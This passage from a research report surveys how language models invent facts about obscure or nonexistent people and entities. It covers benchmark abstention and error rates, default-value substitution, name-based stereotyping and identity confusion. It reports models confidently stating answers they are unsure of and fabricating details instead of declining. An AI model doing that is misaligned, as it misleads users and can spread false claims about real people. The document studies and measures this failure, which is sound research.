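Nearly all of this evidence comes from models small enough to run on modest equipment, because researchers need a model's parameters to read or change its activity, and developers of the leading commercial models rarely share them. Lindsey and colleagues could study Claude because they worked for its developer, and even they chose a lightweight model.

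Studies of small models can establish that a mechanism exists, and here several unrelated model families have similar signals. Larger models have useful signals too. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to flag invented names, dates and citations while Llama-3.3-70B wrote long answers. A simple detector reached an AUROC of 0.87, and one that slightly modified the model reached 0.90. A common alternative, which compares the meanings of several sampled answers, reached 0.71. These scores are approximate because another AI model with web search labelled the training examples, and a human checker agreed with its labels in 84% of 50 cases. The study also doesn't separate associated from detached errors, so it can't show whether associated errors are easier to detect in a larger model.

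Results from small models don't reliably show how strong the signal is in a particular system or how often that system acts on it. Kazei tested how much a model's internal activity improves predictions of whether its answer will be correct, compared with using the question's wording alone. On two public question sets, internal activity added 21 to 25 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B, two to six times as much as for Qwen3-1.7B. A Qwen model with more than twice as many parameters hardly differed from the smaller one. He notes that Meta post-trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it had confidently answered wrongly, while the reports on the other two model families describe nothing similar. If that explains the difference, a developer's training choices may matter more than model size.

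Kazei and Brzezinka also leave open what happens when a model thinks before answering, because both switched thinking off in the Qwen models and measured the activity before the first word of the answer. A model that thinks first may write several sentences about Maren Oldquist before it answers or declines. Those sentences could reveal that it has no information about her birthplace, or they could contain an invented career that makes her name look more familiar than it is.

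## How often do models invent an answer instead of saying they do not know?

A test can mark each reply as correct, wrong or an abstention. Accuracy, the share of correct replies, is a poor measure of how often a model invents an answer because it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. A model that gets 70% of questions right may get the other 30% wrong, decline to answer them, or do some of each.

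Two Google models illustrate this. In March 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, listed Gemini 3 Pro at 56% correct on its test AA-Omniscience and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 55%. The test asks for facts from fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its main score is

net score = % correct − % wrong

so an abstention counts as zero. Gemini 3 Pro had a net score of 16 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 33, and subtraction gives the rest:

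| | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 56% | 55% |
| Wrong | 40% | 22% |
| Declined or partly answered | 4% | 23% |
| Wrong, as a share of all replies that were not correct | 91% | 49% |

Over a thousand questions, the older model would give about 180 more wrong answers than the newer one, although the two score about the same on the usual measure of knowledge. The test does not separate kinds of error, so "wrong" here includes substitution and identity confusion as well as fabrication.

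Artificial Analysis calls the last row the hallucination rate, while Sun and colleagues use that name for the second row. The two can differ widely. In April, Artificial Analysis had GPT-5.5 at 57% correct with a net score of 20, which means it answered 37% of the questions wrongly. A blog post from June, *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), gives the same model's hallucination rate as 86%. Both figures are right, because 37 is 86% of the 43 questions in every hundred that GPT-5.5 did not answer correctly. The 86% does not mean that most of its answers were invented.

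### The first measurements by rarity

Sun and colleagues reported all three rates for head, middle and tail entities in 2023, for models without access to search.

| Model | Entities | Correct | Wrong | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Head | 40% | 23% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | Middle | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | Tail | 19% | 16% | 65% |
| Llama 2 70B | Head | 16% | 30% | 54% |
| Llama 2 70B | Middle | 13% | 33% | 54% |
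| Llama 2 70B | Tail | 6% | 39% | 55% |

Unlike GPT-4, Llama 2 abstained at almost the same rate for common and rare entities, so its errors increased as the entities became rarer. When GPT-4 did answer questions about the rarest entities, it was right only 54% of the time.

FActScore, another test from 2023, splits a generated biography into individual claims, checks each one against Wikipedia and reports the results separately for common and rare subjects. It catches errors that a test of short answers would miss, such as an award the person never won, but it works only for people who have a Wikipedia article.

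### Asking about things that do not exist

It is hard to tell whether a model should have declined to answer a question about a real entity, because nobody knows exactly what the model learned about it. *PhantomBench*, published in June 2026, avoids this problem by using questions about things that don't exist, so any substantive answer is invented.

Its researchers made up 25,510 entities from the names of real things such as festivals, elections, accidents and creative works. They split these names into common patterns, such as "Battle for", and rarer pieces, such as "Wagner", then recombined them into names like "Battle for Wagner" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They also made up 36,901 technical terms by swapping or blending words, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". They then searched Dolma, an open training collection of more than 2.3 trillion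 tokens, and discarded every name that appeared in it. A few of the remaining names may still belong to something real, particularly if they were coined after 2023.

For each name, the researchers asked the models whether it exists, what it means, and when and where it originated or took place. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each reply as abstaining or not. On 120 checked replies, its labels agreed with those of human judges at least as well as the judges agreed with each other. The table shows the share of replies that did not abstain for some of the 21 models, on a subset of about 1,000 invented entities.

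| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8% | 24% | 33% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 33% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning effort) | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |

How a question is worded can matter more than the model's apparent knowledge. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, nearly always answered that an invented event did not exist when asked directly, but usually gave a location when asked where the event took place. Most questions about people are of this second type. Someone who asks where Maren Oldquist was born assumes she exists.

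Larger models did not consistently do better. Qwen 3 improved up to 14 billion parameters but got much worse at 32 billion, and Llama's 70-billion-parameter version invented more than the 8-billion one. Reasoning models generally did badly on everything except the direct question, but GPT-OSS did better with medium reasoning effort than with low, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the poor results. At medium and high effort, GPT-OSS often ran out of space before it answered, and the researchers excluded those replies. Specialised training had mixed effects. A legal version of Mistral 7B answered 90% of questions about invented terms in its own field, compared with 64% for the general model, while medical training cut Gemma 3 4B's rate from 90% to 47%.

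A model can decline to answer a question and still invent details in the same reply. The researchers read 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found that 23 also made specific claims about something related. Of those 23, 11 contained false information. The test would count a reply such as "I have no record of Maren Oldquist, but the Oldquists are a well-known Malmö family" as a success.

To test whether invented names are a good stand-in for rare ones, the researchers asked eight models the same questions about real things with at most 15 matches in Dolma and real things with at least 500. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name, the abstention rate on invented names correlated at 0.76 with the rate on rare names, but at only 0.32 with the rate on common ones. The first figure partly reflects general caution, since a model that declines often will do so for both invented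 and rare names. Llama 3.1 8B and two of the Qwen models, which did best on invented names, also declined more often than others on common real names. The much lower correlation for common names suggests that caution isn't the whole explanation. However, a correlation between averages does not show that the two rates are equal, or that a model would treat a particular obscure festival as it treats an invented one.

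### The models of late 2026

*PhantomBench*'s newest models date from 2025. For current ones, the most useful public figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision from October 2026 that dropped questions most models had come to answer correctly. The test allows no web search. On 1 November the figures for two leading models were as follows:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
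|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or partly answered | 10% | 37% |
| Wrong, as a share of all replies that were not correct | 69% | 11% |

(Carbon's accuracy is the only value that fits its published net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11%. Its column adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

Current models therefore differ more in how often they invent answers than in how much they know. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the list but still answered more than one question in five incorrectly. Both models score well above those from a year earlier. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even leading models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they were wrong nearly as often as right.

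A model that gets few answers right can also have a low hallucination rate. In September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the list, 1%. It is a tiny model that almost always declined to answer when it did not have the right answer.

A newer version of a model can be less cautious than its predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports results on the public AA-Omniscience questions without web search. Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5, and so gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones. These increases nearly cancelled out in the net score, which was 0.57, slightly below that of Mythos 5. A developer looking only at that score would see almost no change, although more people would receive false answers.

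Guessing raises a model's expected net score when its confidence is above 50%. That threshold may be reasonable for trivia, but a person whose criminal record or medical history is in question would probably want a much higher one.

OpenAI's PersonQA test consists of questions and publicly available facts about people. According to OpenAI's *evaluations hub*, it measures accuracy on the questions a model attempts, and the models cannot browse the web. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives no PersonQA result. Its section on hallucination instead reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT conversations where users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Because OpenAI chose conversations where earlier models had failed, a new model could do better on them without being more accurate in general. The section also does not state whether the models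 could search.

Accuracy alone does not show how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, reports 70.2% correct on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version of the SimpleQA questions. The other 29.8% could be any mix of wrong answers and declined questions. It also reports that on a multilingual test built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, the model was wrong 12.1% of the time and unsure 55.2% of the time, so it can decline often when the facts are obscure enough.

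### What abstaining costs

A model could avoid every false statement by never answering, but it would then withhold its correct answers too. The better it can distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones, the fewer correct answers it has to withhold to avoid a given number of wrong ones.

Yona and colleagues point out that calibration alone does not let a model choose which answers to withhold. A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. It needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. In the studies they review, discrimination usually has an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85.

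Yona and colleagues simulated a model with an AUROC of 0.71 that is wrong on 25% of questions when it answers everything. Reducing its errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. If the rates refer to all questions, the model gives up about 39 correct answers per hundred questions to avoid 20 wrong ones. The share of correct answers discarded drops to about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and below 5% only at 0.95 or above. They conjecture that models may never separate truth from error well enough to avoid this trade-off. On SimpleQA Verified, they found that most leading models answered nearly everything and that the more reliable ones had given up correct answers to reduce their errors.

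Results from Gemini 4 Carbon, a later model, suggest that the trade-off is less severe than the simulation implies. Carbon got 59% of questions right and 5% wrong. If it had also withheld 52% of its correct answers, it would have started with correct answers to 59/0.48, or about 123%, of the questions, which is impossible. Carbon must therefore be considerably better than the simulated model at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones, at least on this test. Its scores don't show how many correct answers it withheld.

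### Should a model say "probably" instead?

Yona and colleagues proposed in May 2026 that a model should give an uncertain answer with a degree of doubt that matches its internal state, rather than suppress the answer or state it flatly. They call this faithful uncertainty. They judge the internal state by consistency, counting a model as confident if it would give the same answer when asked again and as uncertain if it would often give conflicting answers.

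If a well-calibrated model is 60% confident on a group of questions and must avoid errors, it has to decline them all, including the 60% it would have got right. Under the proposal, it answers them all and marks its answers as doubtful. Asked where Maren Oldquist was born, it might reply that she was probably born in Copenhagen but that it isn't sure.

A model can express doubt without access to the right answer, because it needs only its own uncertainty. Current models are far from doing this well. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Training models to do this is also difficult, because a fixed set of examples that teaches doubt about certain facts will be wrong for any model that has learned those facts. A model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a name looks rare, instead of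 drawing on its actual uncertainty.

In reply to the objection that users prefer decisive answers, Yona and colleagues say that a model can flag a single date or line of code without hedging everything. For obscure people, a more serious problem is that a model can be consistently wrong. It may give "Copenhagen" every time for a Danish translator because so many Danish translators live there, and by their definition it should then sound confident. They call such errors "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge can remove them, but a model is least likely to gain more knowledge about rarely mentioned people.

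A hedged error falls outside their definition of hallucination, but "Possibly Hobro" is just as false as "Hobro", and a reader may drop the "possibly" when repeating it. This hardly matters for a birthplace, where a tentative answer may give a researcher something to check, but if the answer would accuse someone, it would usually be better for the model not to guess.

### People without a public record

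Almost none of these figures concern private individuals. Sun and colleagues took their questions from databases of films, books, scholarly papers and Wikipedia facts. PersonQA uses public facts. AA-Omniscience covers professional and academic fields, and *PhantomBench* removed people from its only source of names that included them. The practical reason is that a test needs an answer key, and there may be no public document to supply one for someone like a retired postmaster. Publishing his details to test models would also invade his privacy.

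This gap could bias the results in either direction. A model has fewer true facts to report about a private person than about almost any entity in these tests, so it can go wrong on more questions. But some models, like Gemma-4-12B in Brzezinka's experiment, decline to answer far more readily when the subject is a person, so *PhantomBench*'s rates for festivals and elections may overstate how often such models invent answers about people.

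One way to check a model's answers about a person is to have that person grade them. Monperrus (2026), a researcher at the Swedish university KTH, tested 29 models on his own biography and marked the errors himself. Several invented nothing, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is encouraging, but he is one person with a public academic record, and a model that declined to answer would also have invented nothing. The method would work for people with no public record if enough volunteers graded answers about themselves.

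Until somebody does this, the most relevant published figure for a private person is probably the share of wrong answers among replies that were not correct, because a model will rarely have the correct answer. For the two models of November 2026, that share was 69% and 11%. Neither figure is a reliable forecast for a postmaster, because on many of the questions the model was misled by something it had learned about a well-documented subject, and there is less to mislead it when the name is unknown.

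## What do models put in place of the missing facts?

When a model answers without having the fact, it often gives a detail that would be ordinary for that kind of person or entity. For example, it may say that a translator was born in her country's capital, or that someone named Smith wrote an obscure paper.

Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "The Danish translator Maren Oldquist was born in". If her name doesn't lead to a birthplace, the other words still narrow the answer. "Born in" calls for a place, "Danish" for one in Denmark, and "translator" perhaps for a large city. The model's probabilities then reduce to

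P(town | name, Danish, translator) ≈ P(town | Danish, translator)

The right-hand side is roughly each town's share of the birthplaces of Danish translators in the training text, and Copenhagen probably has the largest share. Zucchet and colleagues trained a small model that learned overall frequencies like these before it learned anything about individuals.

Substitution and fabrication can therefore have the same source. A program that always takes the most probable token will answer "Copenhagen" every time. One that picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities will sometimes answer "Hobro", because a few Danish translators come from small towns.

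An unfamiliar name can also contain clues. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) describes a system that predicts nationality from a name. A language model recalls famous people who share the name, such as Kakuei Tanaka for "Tanaka", and the system takes a vote among their nationalities. A model that has no information about a particular Tanaka can still connect the name with Japan, and then with Japanese cities and universities.

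### Are the wrong answers better known than the right ones?

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. They measured an answer's popularity by how many of Wikipedia's language editions cover it. They also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the answer and the subject of the question.

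Roughly 40–70% of the wrong answers from GPT-3.5, the model behind early versions of ChatGPT, were more popular than the correct answer, depending on the type of question. Some 20–40% of the wrong answers appeared with the subject in more articles than the correct answer did, as when a model names a film's producer as its director.

The range from 40% to 70% hides a large difference between the three types of question. These are the figures for the questions GPT-3.5 got wrong:

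| Question | Median popularity of the correct answer | Median popularity of the model's answer | Different answers, as a share of all wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director of a film | 21 | 5 | 79% |
| Performer of a song | 31.5 | 39 | 82% |
| Birthplace of a player | 75 | 186 | 13% |

For films, the typical wrong answer was less well known than the real director. Even a 40% share of wrong answers better known than the real director does not indicate a preference for famous names, because a name picked at random from the correct answers to the other questions would be better known about half the time. For birthplaces, the model clearly preferred famous answers. It gave each wrong city for seven or eight players on average, and these were mostly large, well-known cities.

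The difference probably comes from the number of plausible answers. Many players come from a few big cities, so a model that doesn't know a player's birthplace has an obvious default. No single director made more than a tiny share of films, so there is no similar default for a film's director. Models are therefore more likely to give a popular value when asked for a person's birthplace, nationality or profession than when asked for her mother's name.

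Ni and colleagues also examined the probability the model gave to its own wrong answers. For films and songs, this probability was higher when the answer and the subject appeared together in more Wikipedia articles (correlations of 0.50 and 0.66, after controlling for the popularity of each). For birthplaces there was almost no relationship (0.04), perhaps because Wikipedia rarely mentions a player and a city together. These findings are only correlations, and they use Wikipedia as a proxy for the training data. They are consistent with Cheang and colleagues' finding that, inside models, errors based on a real association resemble successful recall.

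### The overshadowing law

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how strongly a common answer displaces a rare one. They used pairs of statements that share most of their words. For example, "Happy New" continues with "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" with "Day". A model that gives too little weight to "Groundhog" will continue "Happy Groundhog" with "Year".

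Counting every such pair in real text is practically impossible, so the researchers made their own. They put together sentences from tokens in a model's vocabulary, without any meaning, and trained models on them from scratch. In each set, *m* sentences had one ending and *n* sentences had another, and the ratio between them ranged from 2:1 to 100:1. After training, they gave the models the beginnings of the sentences and recorded the endings. The result was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

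*R*(*P*) = α log(*P*/*P*_c)

- *P* is *m*/*n*, the number of sentences with the common ending for each one with the rare ending.
- *R* is the relative hallucination rate. It is the probability that the model gives the common ending to a sentence that should have the rare one, divided by the probability that it gives the common ending where that ending is correct.
- α is the slope. With logarithms to base 10, *R* rises by α each time *P* grows tenfold.
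- *P*_c is a constant, the ratio at which the fitted line reaches zero.

To see what the formula implies, take α = 0.2 and *P*_c = 0.5, which are made-up values. Suppose the training text gives Copenhagen as the birthplace of five Danish translators for each one from Svendborg. Then

*R* = 0.2 × log₁₀(5/0.5) = 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

If the model correctly gives Copenhagen for 90% of the translators born there, it will also give Copenhagen for 0.2 × 90% = 18% of those born in Svendborg. If the number of translators from Copenhagen grows to fifty for each one from Svendborg, *R* rises to 0.2 × log₁₀(100) = 0.4 and the error rate doubles to 36%, even though the fact about Svendborg appears just as often as before.

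The formula gives a negative rate when *P* is below *P*_c, so it can hold only over a limited range. Within the range that Zhang and colleagues tested, it also worked fairly well for ordinary language. They gave existing models further training on artificial facts, such as five events that took place in Dubai and one in Istanbul, and the models tended to answer "Dubai" for all six. Across several tasks of this kind, the line fitted to the meaningless sentences predicted the error rate to within 8% of its actual value on average.

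The researchers argue that competition, and not rarity alone, causes these errors, so that even a fairly common fact can lose to a more common one. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because each set they describe has a single rare statement and only the number of common ones changes. It doesn't show whether a birthplace that appears twenty times against a thousand rivals would do as badly as one that appears once against fifty.

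They also found that *R* rose with the logarithm of model size, which seems to contradict the evidence that larger models recall more obscure facts. But *R* covers one kind of error, in sentences that differ by a few tokens, after training on a small artificial text. It does not measure how many facts a model can recall in total. The tests by Li and by Smith and colleagues are better evidence for that.

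Large commercial models make errors that look similar. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote the paper *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, it named Kaplan, who is known for a more famous paper on scaling laws. The correct answer was Yi Tay.

### Invented references and their authors

The same habits appear on a larger scale in lists of scholarly references. Qwen3 8B, one of the weaker models that Smith and colleagues tested, produced 236 references on 24 topics with only 62 different surnames for the first authors. Every topic had at least one reference with a Smith as first author, which amounts to at least one reference in ten overall. The researchers describe such surnames as slot-fillers, common names that the model supplies because the format requires a name.

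Llama 3.2 1B, which is smaller still, gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were to Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, a real book published in 1971. The model gave a different year each time. Here the default value is a whole work, probably because so many texts on the subject cite it.

Larger models use such templates much less. The automated checker found no real source for 42% of the references from the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 13% of those from the 405-billion-parameter one. Other references cite real papers but give a wrong year, journal or co-author, and these errors are harder for a reader to notice than a completely invented paper.

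Author lists from stronger models also tend towards what is usual. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked for the authors. On an error scale from 0 (a perfect list) to 1 (an entirely wrong one), all three models scored above 0.98 for papers with at most two citations and between 0.17 and 0.36 for the most cited papers. The prompt did not allow "I don't know" as an answer, so an assistant that is free to decline might invent fewer names.

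Papers in the test had 3.7 authors on average. When a paper had a single author, the models gave an average of 2.5 names, of which 2.3 were wrong. For papers with eleven or more authors, they gave an average of 10 names, of which 7 were wrong. The models evidently adjusted the length of the list to some extent, but they gave too many names for single-author papers.

Although they are trained mostly on English text, models overall show little tendency to replace Japanese or Russian authors with English ones. Chinese names made up 16.2% of the real authors and 17.3% of the invented ones, and the other groups matched about as closely. A skew appeared only when Zhong and colleagues counted each distinct invented name once. English names were then about 1.5 times as common as in the real literature, and Russian names about two thirds as common. The researchers used a program that guesses origin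 from surnames, which is unreliable for individuals but good enough for totals.

*NameBERT* (2026) reports a similar result for 1,041 SimpleQA questions whose answer is a person's name. GPT-4o got about a third of them right, and the overall mix of name origins in its wrong answers largely matched the mix in the correct names. Both comparisons use totals, which would not change if a model replaced ten Korean names with English ones and ten English names with Korean ones.

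### When the default is right

A default answer can also be correct, and then it looks exactly like knowledge. Models could often answer the country questions in *When Not to Trust Language Models* from the place's name alone. A related set includes a question about the capital of the "canton of Marseille-Belsunce", a name that contains the answer, Marseille.

Guessing a place's location from the sound of its name can work for French villages, but it fails when the name is misleading. GPT-3, for example, replied that Pierre, the capital of South Dakota, is in France.

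Accuracy therefore overstates what a model knows about obscure people. Suppose that 40 out of 100 little-known Danish translators were born in Copenhagen. A model with no information about any of them can score 40% by always answering "Copenhagen", but it will be wrong about everyone born elsewhere. To find out what the model has learned, a researcher would have to ask mainly about people whose true answer is unusual for their name or profession.

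Plausible guesses can also raise scores on multiple-choice tests. Zhong and colleagues showed GPT-4o four lists of authors for each paper and asked it to pick the real one. For papers with at most two citations, where it could name almost no authors, it scored 79% on a scale where guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100. They conclude that the model has usually stored the names it fails to recall. Some of the score could come from plausibility instead, since a study of Japanese patients probably has Japanese authors. When the wrong lists included a real collaborator of the first author, the score dropped but stayed far above chance, so plausibility probably doesn't explain all of it.

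### Faces for unfamiliar names

Image models face the same problem, because a picture of a person has to include some face. For *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) collected the names and photographs of 1,269 people with Wikipedia pages, from celebrities to people whose pages hardly anyone reads. For each name they made up a similar one that probably belongs to nobody famous, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. Four open image models, two versions of Stable Diffusion XL and two of Flux.1, then produced four pictures for every name. All four models are now fairly old.

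A face-recognition program turned each picture into a vector *e* of length 1, so that vectors for pictures of the same person point in similar directions. The researchers calculated three quantities from these vectors.

Reference similarity is the average of *e*ᵢ · *e*_real over the four pictures, where *e*_real comes from the person's photograph. It is high when the model draws the actual person.

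Dispersion measures how much the four pictures differ from each other. If *ē* is the average of the *k* vectors, then

δ = (1/*k*) Σ ‖*e*ᵢ − *ē*‖² = 1 − ‖*ē*‖²

δ is 0 for four identical faces and 0.75 for four faces with nothing in common, whose vectors are at right angles to each other. The made-up names had an average δ of 0.58 on the base version of Stable Diffusion XL.

Centroid similarity measures how closely the average face for one name matches the most similar average face for any other name in the collection. A high value suggests a generic face that the model also draws for other people.

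The models were more likely to give famous people their own faces. The correlation between reference similarity and the logarithm of page views was between 0.36 and 0.53, depending on the model, so fame accounted for roughly 13–28% of the variation in reference similarity. Dispersion and centroid similarity, which require no photograph, together accounted for 58% on the base version of Stable Diffusion XL and 33–44% on the other three models. Dispersion alone accounted for only 14% on the faster Flux model. The researchers suspect that faster models like this one draw less varied pictures in general. If so, four similar faces from such a model are weak evidence that it has learned what somebody looks like.

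For the least famous tenth of the people, the two measures could not distinguish the real names from the made-up ones (AUROC of 0.41–0.56). *PhantomBench* found a similar result with text, where models treated rare real things like nonexistent ones.

When models draw a face for an unfamiliar name, they rely on what they associate with the name. Alper and colleagues blended the pictures for each of a few such names into one average face. The averages for "Gertrude Schwartz" and "Mehmet Demir" reflected the gender, ethnicity and age that the model associates with each name, though these few examples only illustrate the pattern and don't measure it. The program's similarity scores are also less reliable for some groups. They agreed with human judgments better for White faces (a correlation of 0.74) than for Black (0.44) or Asian ones (0.36), and about 74% of the people in the collection are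 White.

### What a name suggests about its owner

If a model fills gaps with whatever usually goes with a name, the details it invents about a person will depend on the ethnicity or gender the name suggests. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025, *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*) asked four models to write profiles of people, including their religion, politics, sexual orientation and social class. Some prompts stated the person's ethnicity or gender, and others gave only a name that suggested it. The table shows what GPT-4o-mini produced from names alone, with 50 profiles for each group.

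| Names suggesting | Christian | Jewish | Muslim | Buddhist | Lower class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4% | 80% | 8% | 2% | 44% |
| Black | 30% | 0% | 46% | 2% | 50% |
| Hispanic | 74% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 46% |
| Asian | 36% | 0% | 30% | 20% | 28% |

Gender mattered too. The model described 86% of the people with female names as Christian, but only 54% of those with male names. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 43% and 6%.

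The 80% in the first row looks odd, and it probably reflects the names on the list more than how the model treats White people in general. When the prompt called the person White and gave no name, GPT-4o-mini always made the person Christian. It did the same for Black and Hispanic people and made 98% of Asian people Buddhist, so explicit labels produced cruder stereotypes than names did.

Models' defaults sometimes differ from what is common in the population. GPT-4o-mini described nearly everyone as politically liberal, whatever their name, and described 93% of the people with male names and 89% of those with female names as gay or bisexual. One possible reason for the latter is that texts seldom mention a person's sexual orientation unless it is a minority one, so the orientation mentioned most often in text is not the most common one in life. Post-training could also have contributed,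 and the study's results do not show how much each contributed.

These profiles described imaginary people, so none of the details were false statements about anyone. A model with no information about a real person has the same clues, but it may decline to answer. The study did not measure how often the defaults would appear in answers about real people.

Models can fall back on defaults even when they are given a text about the person. *AdvSumm* (2025) examines summarisation programs that sometimes add a nationality that fits the person's name but not the article. BART, an older summarisation model, did this for Asian nationalities considerably more often than a version trained to avoid such errors. For a few pairs of countries, though, that training made the errors slightly more frequent.

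## When does a model take one person for another?

Some false details are not typical values but facts about another particular person. Such identity confusion can come about in three ways:

- Two people share a name or part of one, and facts about Karin Oldquist end up in an answer about Maren.
- An unfamiliar name resembles a better-known one. If somebody asks about a "Karen Oldquist", a model may treat the name as a misspelling of Karin's, although a real Karen exists.
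- Texts connect a person with an event in which somebody else played the main part. If Maren had translated a murderer's memoirs, a model might describe her as the murderer.

### Working out whom a name refers to

A mention is a piece of text that refers to an entity, such as "Maren Oldquist", "Oldquist" or "the translator". One mention can refer to several entities, and one entity can have many mentions. To decide whom "Oldquist" refers to, a reader can combine how often the name refers to each woman with how well the surrounding words fit her. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

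P(Maren | name, context) / P(Karin | name, context) = [P(Maren | name) / P(Karin | name)] × [P(context | Maren) / P(context | Karin)]

Suppose that "Oldquist" refers to the swimmer in 98 texts out of 100 and to Maren, the translator, in two. Without other clues, the odds that a question about "Oldquist" means Maren are 2 to 98. If the question mentions Copenhagen, and that word is ten times as common in texts about Maren as in texts about the swimmer, the odds rise to 20 to 98, or a 17% chance. If it instead mentions Portuguese novels, which are 500 times as common in texts about her, the odds rise to 1,000 to 98, or 91%.

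Training rewards good predictions, so a language model's answers should reflect both kinds of evidence, even though the model has no list of people to choose from and doesn't explicitly do this calculation. When a question contains little besides a name, the better-known person has a large advantage.

### Do models keep entities apart internally?

In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) examined how five open models represent about 160,000 sentences from a dataset that links every mention to the entity it refers to. The models, all now old, were GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

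A model processes a name before it reaches the words that follow. The researchers therefore gave it each sentence twice and took its representation of the name from the second copy. They compressed each representation to 20 numbers, found the centre of all the representations of an entity, and treated the region around that centre as the entity's cluster. They then calculated two shares. Purity is the share of the representations in the cluster that really belong to the entity, and inverse purity is the share of the entity's representations that fall inside the cluster. For example, if Barack Obama's cluster contains 90 of his 100 mentions and 30 mentions of other people, then

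purity = 90/120 = 0.75, inverse purity = 90/100 = 0.90

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82

Sakata and colleagues plotted F1 against the difficulty of the names and measured the area under the curve, which is roughly the average score across all difficulties. This is different from the AUROC used for error detectors. The models scored 0.8–0.9 on names that can refer to several entities, and 0.66–0.8 on entities that go by very different names. Fixed word vectors, which ignore context, did much worse.

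Llama 2 7B evidently uses the surrounding words to distinguish entities that share a name. Before its first layer, it mixed up mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state, but by the eighth layer it had separated them. Its overall score on ambiguous names rose from 0.38 to 0.87 over the same layers.

Entities with dissimilar names were harder. The basketball club Saski Baskonia has also played as Taugrés, and Llama 2 7B scored only 0.5 on it. The researchers also had this model complete sentences about where or when organisations were founded and where they were headquartered, using each organisation's various names. For organisations whose names were similar to each other, 71% of the completions agreed with the most common one, compared with only 39% for organisations whose names were very different.

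These results are encouraging for well-documented entities but show little about rare people, because the researchers left out entities with fewer than five mentions. They also used the correct labels to compress the representations, which may make the clusters look tidier than they are.

The measure of ambiguity is another problem for rare people. It is the entropy

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of a name's mentions that refer to entity *i*. With logarithms to base 2, a name that two people share equally has an entropy of 1, while "Oldquist", with its split of 98 to 2, has an entropy of 0.14. By this measure the name is hardly ambiguous. That is a fair description for Karin, but Maren is the one a model is likely to get wrong.

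### When one meaning is more popular

An older study, *To Know or Not To Know* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024), shows that popularity can strongly affect which meaning of a name a model chooses. The researchers used 49 names that each belong to a company and to something else, such as an animal, a place or a person. They first checked that six models, including GPT-4o, could describe both meanings when told which one to describe. Then they asked for a property that fits only one meaning, such as the speed of Jaguar or the founding year of Apple, and recorded which meaning the model chose, regardless of whether its answer was correct.

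The models chose the correct meaning 85.3% of the time on average. That figure includes questions with a hint, such as "company Apple". Without a hint, they were right 85.4% of the time when the question called for the meaning they generally preferred, and 74.5% when it called for the other.

When the researchers asked for Boeing's date of birth, no model took the name to mean the founder, William Boeing, even though only a person has a date of birth and the company's Wikipedia page had just one and a half times as many views as his. Page views probably understate the company's advantage, since few texts call the founder simply "Boeing". Models tended to choose the person for Tesla and Disney, where the person's page is more popular.

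All of these models are outdated. Telling a company from its founder is also easier than telling two people apart. A question about a date of birth makes sense for both Maren and Karin, so it doesn't help a model distinguish them.

### Misspelt and borrowed famous names

In *When the Text Is Silent* (November 2026), which covers people and current models, Wang and Song took 995 of the most viewed people on English Wikipedia and gave each up to four comparison names. One kept the first name and changed the surname, one kept the surname and changed the first name, one differed from the full name by a single edit, and one was an unrelated invented name that suggested the same region and gender. They dropped any comparison name that belonged to a fairly prominent person.

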